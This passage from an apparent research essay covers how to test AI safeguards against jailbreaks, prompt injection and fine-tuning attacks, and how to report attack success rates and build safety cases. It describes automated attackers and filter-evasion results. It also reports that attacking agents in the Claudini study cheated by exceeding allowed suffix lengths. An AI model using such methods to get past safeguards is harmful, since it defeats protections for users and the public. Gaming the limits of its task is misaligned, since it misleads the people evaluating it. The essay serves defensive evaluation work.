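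Testing a random sample takes fewer runs than testing all 216 configurations. If 10 configurations break the safeguard, a random sample of 40 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one breaks it, the chance falls to 19%. A random sample also gives a fair estimate of the average over the grid, and the team can run the same 40 configurations on every safeguard it wants to compare. The team can also draw learning rates from a continuous range instead of using only three, which lets it try 40 different values in 40 runs.

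Guided search, which TamperBench uses, should find a strong attack sooner because it learns from earlier trials. It can also cover a wide range of settings. Hossain and colleagues, for example, let the learning rate vary up to a thousandfold. The average result over such a search means little, because the software spends more trials on settings that work. The search also tries different configurations on each defence, which is fair for comparing worst cases but not for comparing how well defences generalise.

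Guided search can also overfit. *Claudini* describes a search that tuned 25 existing attack methods with 100 trials each. The attacks kept improving on the targets used for tuning, but soon stopped improving on held-out targets. Testers should rerun the winning configuration with new seeds and new questions, and report that result instead of its score from the search.

For most teams, the best choice is probably to use a random sample of the sealed configurations for step 5 and keep guided search for step 6. Running 40 sampled configurations with three seeds each, a 40-trial search and five repeats of the search's best configuration takes 165 runs, about a quarter of the full grid. A team could run the full grid on a smaller model to see which axes matter, but should be careful about dropping any. For example, extra optimisers did not help the attacks in TamperBench, but a new optimiser helped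 to break circuit breakers.

### The adaptive phase

In the adaptive phase, the attackers should have the design documents, the code and the sealed results. They should be free to ignore the suite and try anything the threat model allows. They can use the sealed results to decide where to start. For example, if the low learning rate did unusually well, they can study what happens in the first few steps, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR.

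Developers who tune a defence against a particular attack also need to search for new attacks afterwards, as Hossain and colleagues did with Booster.

Skilled attackers are expensive, so several groups have tried to automate the work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that targets AI agents without knowing which defence it faces. It keeps a ranked list of injections and how often each one worked. A language model studies the list, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes a new injection. This repeats for a few rounds. The researchers tested ten defences on five models.

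PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that model, and AutoDojo succeeded more often than the fixed attacks against all of them except Progent. Because the attacker knows so little, these results underestimate what an informed attacker could do.

*Claudini* gives agents much more access. They can see the model's gradients, read more than 30 published attack methods and write new ones, under a fixed limit on computation. One target was an OpenAI safety filter with public weights. On 40 requests that the agents had not seen, the best existing method got past the filter 47.5% of the time and the best new one 80%. The agents mostly recombined and tuned published ideas. When they ran out of improvements, they also started to cheat, for example by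 using longer suffixes than allowed. Cheating improved their scores on the training target but not on the held-out ones, which is another reason to score automated attackers on fresh targets.

*Claudini* argues that every new defence should have to withstand attacks of this kind. This is a reasonable minimum for defences whose weights an attacker can get. But it would be a poor substitute for the whole adaptive phase, because the agents worked within one attack family and could miss a weakness that a person would find by asking in a different way.

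Automated attackers have also had trouble with messy code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest agent broke 18 of 24 image-classifier defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 from real research projects. Those results are from 2025, and current agents would probably do better. A failed automated attack is still weak evidence of robustness unless the same agent can break comparable defences that people have already broken.

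### Letting others repeat the test

Independent re-testers need the exact frozen defence, the attack code, the data orders and the scoring software. Without the attack code, they have to write their own, as Derya and Sunar did for JBShield. If the developers cannot publish the weights, they can let outsiders run attacks on the company's machines. For a hosted model, testers also need the company's assurance that it will not suspend their accounts for testing it.

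According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of fine-tuning safeguards often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but the best safeguard that outsiders tested withstood only several hundred.

### Do held-out suites add anything?

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence cannot be considered robust if it fails against any adaptive attack. If they are right, it is hard to see why anyone should also pay for a held-out suite. For example, if an adaptive attack succeeds 95% of the time and the strongest attack in the suite succeeds 40% of the time, the suite does not change the upper bound on robustness set by the adaptive attack.

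The objection is correct about the worst case, but developers also need to know whether they are making progress. Circuit breakers failed completely against an adaptive attack, and R2D2 might too. If the only result reported for each were a 100% attack success rate, a developer choosing between them would not learn that circuit breakers withstood existing attacks much better.

Adaptive results are also hard to compare, as Nasr and colleagues warn about their own figures. A difference in results between two defences may partly reflect how well the attackers understood each one. Ma and colleagues add that attacks involving a person are neither reproducible nor scalable. This is a good reason not to use them as a benchmark, but they can still refute a claim that a defence is unbreakable, since one verified break is enough.

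A held-out suite can also expose a poor adaptive test, because an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one, as happened with Progent, must be weak. Held-out attacks can themselves be strong. In *Claudini*, agents developed attack methods on three older models, using random strings as targets, then applied them to a 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign. Nobody had adapted the methods to that defence, yet the best of them succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing automated method.

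A held-out suite can still lead a team to choose the wrong defence. If the team comparing layered safeguards had used only the genetic search, it would have chosen the guard without learning how much worse the guard did against another family of attacks. A suite's ranking applies to attackers like those in the suite, but determined attackers will look for other methods.

When deciding whether to release a dangerous model, a team should give more weight to results from adaptive attacks than to results from held-out ones, and if it can run only one kind of test, it should choose the adaptive one. A held-out suite is more useful while researchers are still deciding which defences to develop, or when the likely attackers will use public tools with slightly different settings.

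## How to report the result and the confidence it supports

A test of a defence produces counts, such as 3 successful attacks in 200 attempts. Readers want to know how the defence will do against attackers who try more often or use different methods, but they can't infer this from the counts alone.

### What no successes can show

To illustrate, suppose testers make 300 independent attempts against a filter and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

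$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%. It applies only to attacks from the same source as those 300. If the testers picked them from a list of old jailbreaks, the bound applies only to old jailbreaks.

A result of zero also gives little information about how rare a failure is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that if a failure's probability is far below 1/*n*, the rate measured on *n* samples will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is one in 10<sup>10</sup> or one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

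The usual formula for error bars, which assumes that averages follow a bell curve, is unreliable on small tests. When no attempts succeed, it gives an error of zero. For 2 successes in 50 attempts, it gives a 95% interval from −1% to 9%, while an exact method gives 0.5% to 14%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find that such formulas usually greatly understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, but consider them suitable for benchmarks with thousands.

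Attempts are often not independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten attempts on each of 30 requests. If the outcome depends entirely on the request, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. An analysis should therefore group the attempts by request, which statisticians call clustering. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for this kind of analysis, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that clustered standard errors can be over three times as large as the ones researchers typically report.

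### Attackers who try again

The formula applied earlier to Claude Opus 4.5 gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts that each have the same chance *p*:

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.1% per attempt, the chance is still 63%. A test with no successes in 300 attempts therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who can make thousands.

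The formula can be badly wrong if some requests are easier to break than others. As an example, the table shows the percentage of requests that an attacker breaks under two defences that both fail in 1% of attempts.

| Defence | 1 attempt each | 10 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of requests always work, the rest never do | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every request works 1% of the time | 1 | 10 | 63 |

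Testers can't distinguish these defences with one attempt per request, however many requests they use. They need to attempt each request repeatedly, and should report the share of requests for which the defence was broken after, say, one, ten and a hundred attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings, some of which made the replies more random. Under nearly all settings, a single reply was harmful about 20% of the time. But the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 49 tries rose with randomness. More randomness made many requests less likely to draw a harmful reply on any one try, but gave a small chance to others that had almost none.

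### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates should be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and measure those quantities accurately. They found comparisons in well-known jailbreak papers that are like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, which nobody would do in medicine.

One paper reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, while GCG succeeded on 31%. The new attack generated 392 replies per request and used a scoring model to choose the most promising one, while GCG got one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try on every request would succeed on 98% of requests if given 392 tries, so the comparison does not show that the new attack is better.

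Repeating a request is a strong attack on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each and without any jailbreak, and for 83% of the requests at least one reply was judged harmful. An earlier study by other researchers tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model and allowed each method about 50 tries. The best method scored 88%, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

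Requests that don't clearly break the rules can also inflate an attack's success rate. Ten of the same 160 requests were about political activities and were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the rules and judged that answering would clearly break them in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. The earlier study had reported a success rate of over 80% against GPT-4 in this category, but many of the answers it counted as successes may have been ordinary help.

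### Averages that hide a failure

An average over attacks can hide one that succeeds. Suppose 26 attackers each fine-tune a copy of a protected model, then give it a test where guessing scores 25%. The model scores 27% after 25 of the attacks and 70% after the other one. The average is 28.7%, which makes the safeguard look almost perfect, even though anyone who uses the successful attack gets everything the safeguard was meant to hold back.

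A report should give the result for every attacker, identify the most successful one and plot results against attack budget. For jailbreaks, it should also give the share of requests for which at least one attacker broke the defence, which can be much higher than any single attacker's success rate. This share grows as testers add attackers, so it is hard to interpret without the number of attackers and their total budget.

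### The tamper resistance integral

A curve is harder to rank than a number. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, propose a single score for a whole fine-tuning attack, the tamper resistance integral (TRI):

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \int_0^T \mathrm{Safety}(t)\cdot \mathrm{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

Safety at step *t* is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Both were measured every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. The published scores are all below 1, so they are apparently the integral divided by the number of steps.

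Suppose two models both have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and the safety of both falls from 0.7 to 0.3, at step 400 in one and step 50 in the other. A test at the end would give them the same score, but their TRIs are 0.37 and 0.20. Multiplying by capability also prevents a developer from getting a high TRI by making the model useless.

However, very different models can have the same score. A dangerous model with a safety of 0.3 and a capability of 0.9 scores 0.27, the same as a nearly useless model with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.36. A model that never learned much biology also scores well, even if nobody protected it. Of the eleven models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, the highest score, 0.358, went to Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model without any of the tamper defences in the study. The published ranking also averages results across four attacks, so it can hide how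 poorly a model does against the worst one.

Some of the differences are too small to support a ranking. Dahlgren and Muhamed say that a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks on its activations, which scored 0.321, did better than an undefended model, which scored 0.316. But changing the batch size of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, which is more than the difference between the two models. The undefended model was also a later release, Llama 3.1, so the defence may not explain the difference. They used only 100 questions per test, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

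TAR came last, with a TRI of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. TAR's average safety was 0.917, meaning it got only about 8% of the WMDP questions right. Guessing would score 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the software could read. The safety score therefore partly measured damage to the model. Hossain and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested TAR. The separate safety and capability curves, which *TamperTest* also includes, make such damage much easier to notice than the TRI does.

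### The best of many trials

A guided search such as TamperBench's picks the best of 40 trials, and that trial's score is usually too high. Suppose all 40 settings of an attack really succeed 20% of the time, and testers try each on its own sample of 100 requests. Chance shifts each score by about four points, and the best of the 40 will average about 29%. If all 40 settings face the same requests, their scores tend to rise and fall together, so the bias is usually smaller.

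Picking the best-scoring of several attacks or defences makes the winner look too strong. The remedy is to rerun it on fresh prompts and seeds and report the new score, whatever it is.

This bias is different from the real advantage an attacker gains from several tries. If an attacker sends 40 prompts for the same request and one works, he has his answer, and the result needs no correction unless the judge was wrong. Fine-tuning involves both the bias and the advantage, because an attacker can train several models and keep the most harmful one. Testing that model on new questions shows how harmful it is, and repeating the training with new seeds shows how often the attack produces such a model.

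### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. If it catches a share TPR of the harmful replies (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones (the false positive rate), the observed and true success rates are related by

$$\text{observed} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\text{true} + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\text{true})$$

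$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The second line is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges and estimate the two rates from a sample of replies with known labels.

Suppose a judge flags 5% of replies as harmful, with a false positive rate of 4% and a true positive rate of 90%. The corrected rate is (5 − 4)/(90 − 4), or about 1.2%. In 1,000 replies, about 12 are actually harmful and the judge catches 10 or 11 of them, but it flags about 40 harmless ones too.

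The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates used to make it. If the 4% came from 4 mistakes in 100 harmless replies, the true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 10%. The corrected success rate could then be from zero to about 4.4%, before allowing for chance in the 5%. When success is this rare, a person can read every flagged reply, as Nasr and colleagues did, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many successful attacks the judge missed.

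*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, shows how to include this uncertainty in the final interval. Its judge had a false positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was lower. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for the judge's two error rates, and took the middle 95% of the results. Someone testing a defence could do the same with requests in place of papers.

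A judge may also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks actually succeed half the time on each of two models and the judge classifies 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This would happen if the judge caught 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless ones on the first model, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. One judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another put it at 64% and 36%.

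Using one correction for both models does not solve this problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a shared correction can greatly amplify the bias if the judge is weak, because the correction formula then divides by a small number. Testers should estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and each type of attack.

Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. Suppose a defence never fails, and a judge with a 4% false positive rate reads 100 replies to each request. If its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly report about 98% of the requests as broken.

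### Forecasting rare failures

A developer can test thousands of queries before release, but a popular model may receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to try to predict how bad the worst query in a much larger set will be.

They start with the chance that each query draws out the unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did so once. For a specific forbidden answer, the developer can calculate this chance from the probabilities the model gives to each word. A query that appears to fail may then turn out to have a 0.1% chance of working. They found that the highest chance among *n* queries, *Q*(*n*), tends to follow a simple pattern:

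$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k}$$

The constants *c* and *k* come from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose the highest chance is about 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000. The left side of the formula then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest chance will be about 4.6% among 10,000 queries and 13% among 100,000.

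Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries using 900, they came within a factor of ten of the right answer 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, they came that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

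Most of these experiments measured the chance of one exact answer, although a model can word dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. They predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is still more informative than a series of zero results. It assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt, and their larger query sets were at most a thousand times the size of their test sets. The method is therefore best suited to predicting failures in ordinary use or under more of the same attack.

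### What no interval covers

A confidence interval describes how much a result might change if testers repeated the same test with a new sample, but it does not account for attacks that nobody tried. AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 75% of the time. Running the fixed attack many more times would have produced a narrower interval, but one still near zero and far below 75%.

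Testers should report uncertainty from sampling separately from uncertainty about untried attacks. For sampling, they can give an interval. For untried attacks, they can list the attack families they tried and those they left out, say how much effort went into finding new ones, and give the results of leaving one family out of training. They can also ask experts how likely a skilled team is to break the defence within a month, as long as they label the answer as a judgement. Widening the interval by an arbitrary amount would be worse, because readers would think it accounted for untried attacks when it does not.

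The re-tests by Tramèr and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues do not give a failure rate that could replace that judgement, but they are a good reason to expect a defence tested only by its own developers to do worse when someone else attacks it.

### A model claim

A claim should name the attack classes, access, budget, testers and result, so that readers can see what would refute it. Here is an illustration with invented numbers:

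> In March 2026, 40 paid outside testers attacked version 3 of the filter with text jailbreaks. They knew its design but saw only the model's replies. In 2,000 hours, they got detailed answers to 7 of the 20 test requests between them, and no single tester got more than 4. An automated search, fixed in advance and allowed 1,000 queries per request, then succeeded on 12 of 200 new requests (6%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 10%). Two people checked every success. Nobody tested images, fine-tuning or attacks spread over many accounts.

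This claim is longer than "the filter is highly robust", but readers learn much more from it. They can tell, for example, that breaking the filter with an image would reveal a weakness without contradicting the claim, whereas breaking half of a similar set of requests with 1,000 text queries each would show that the 6% greatly overstates the filter's strength. The claim also gives the human and automated results separately because they measure different things.

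The interval applies only to the automated search. With 20 requests and one group of testers, there is no simple interval for what another group might find, so the claim gives the counts and hours instead.

### From a claim to a safety case

Judging whether releasing the model is acceptable requires a safety case. Claims about a filter are part of the evidence for that case, but even a careful claim is not enough on its own.

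Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one for a hosted AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of some large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. Three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one particular route to the harm.
- With the safeguards in place and the developer following its policies, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
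- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Test results support the second claim only if the test requests are typical of what an attacker would need, the tested safeguards are no stronger than the released ones, and the testers are more skilled than the average novice and well paid to succeed. These conditions closely match the parts of the model claim above. For example, if a developer doesn't report who the testers were, a reader can't check whether they were more skilled than the average novice.

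The case then converts testing effort into risk. Each tester's result is a curve of requests answered against time spent. The main test does not ban anyone, so the developer adds the time that a real attacker would lose to account bans, which a separate test estimates. A model of attackers' behaviour uses the result in this equation:

$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

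Here *r* is the number of requests an attacker needs answered, *Q* is the number he would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time he spends getting around the safeguards. The functions *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>post</sub> give his chance of causing the harm after a given time, without and with safeguards. The equation means that with safeguards he needs longer to reach the same chance of success.

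Suppose a novice needs 100 answers for a 10% chance of success and would make five requests a day. This takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 if getting around them adds 40 days. If 20 novices try each year, and half would persist for 20 days but only one in ten for 60, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 1 a year to 0.2. If the expected number without the assistant is 0.1 a year, the safeguards have cut the assistant's contribution from 0.9 to 0.1.

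Nearly all of these inputs are guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their version "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, which seems right as long as the developer shows how the answer changes with the guesses. In this illustration, if three in ten novices would persist for 60 days instead of one in ten, the assistant's contribution would be 0.5 instead of 0.1.

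Policies for what happens after release cover some of the risk from attacks nobody tried. Testers keep attacking the safeguards, and the developer promises to repair them or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the threshold. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough. They accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause the harm within days.

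A developer who has published a model's weights cannot make that promise. They would probably need what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls an inability safety case, an argument that the model is not capable of doing the harm. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss without its safeguards came close to this approach.
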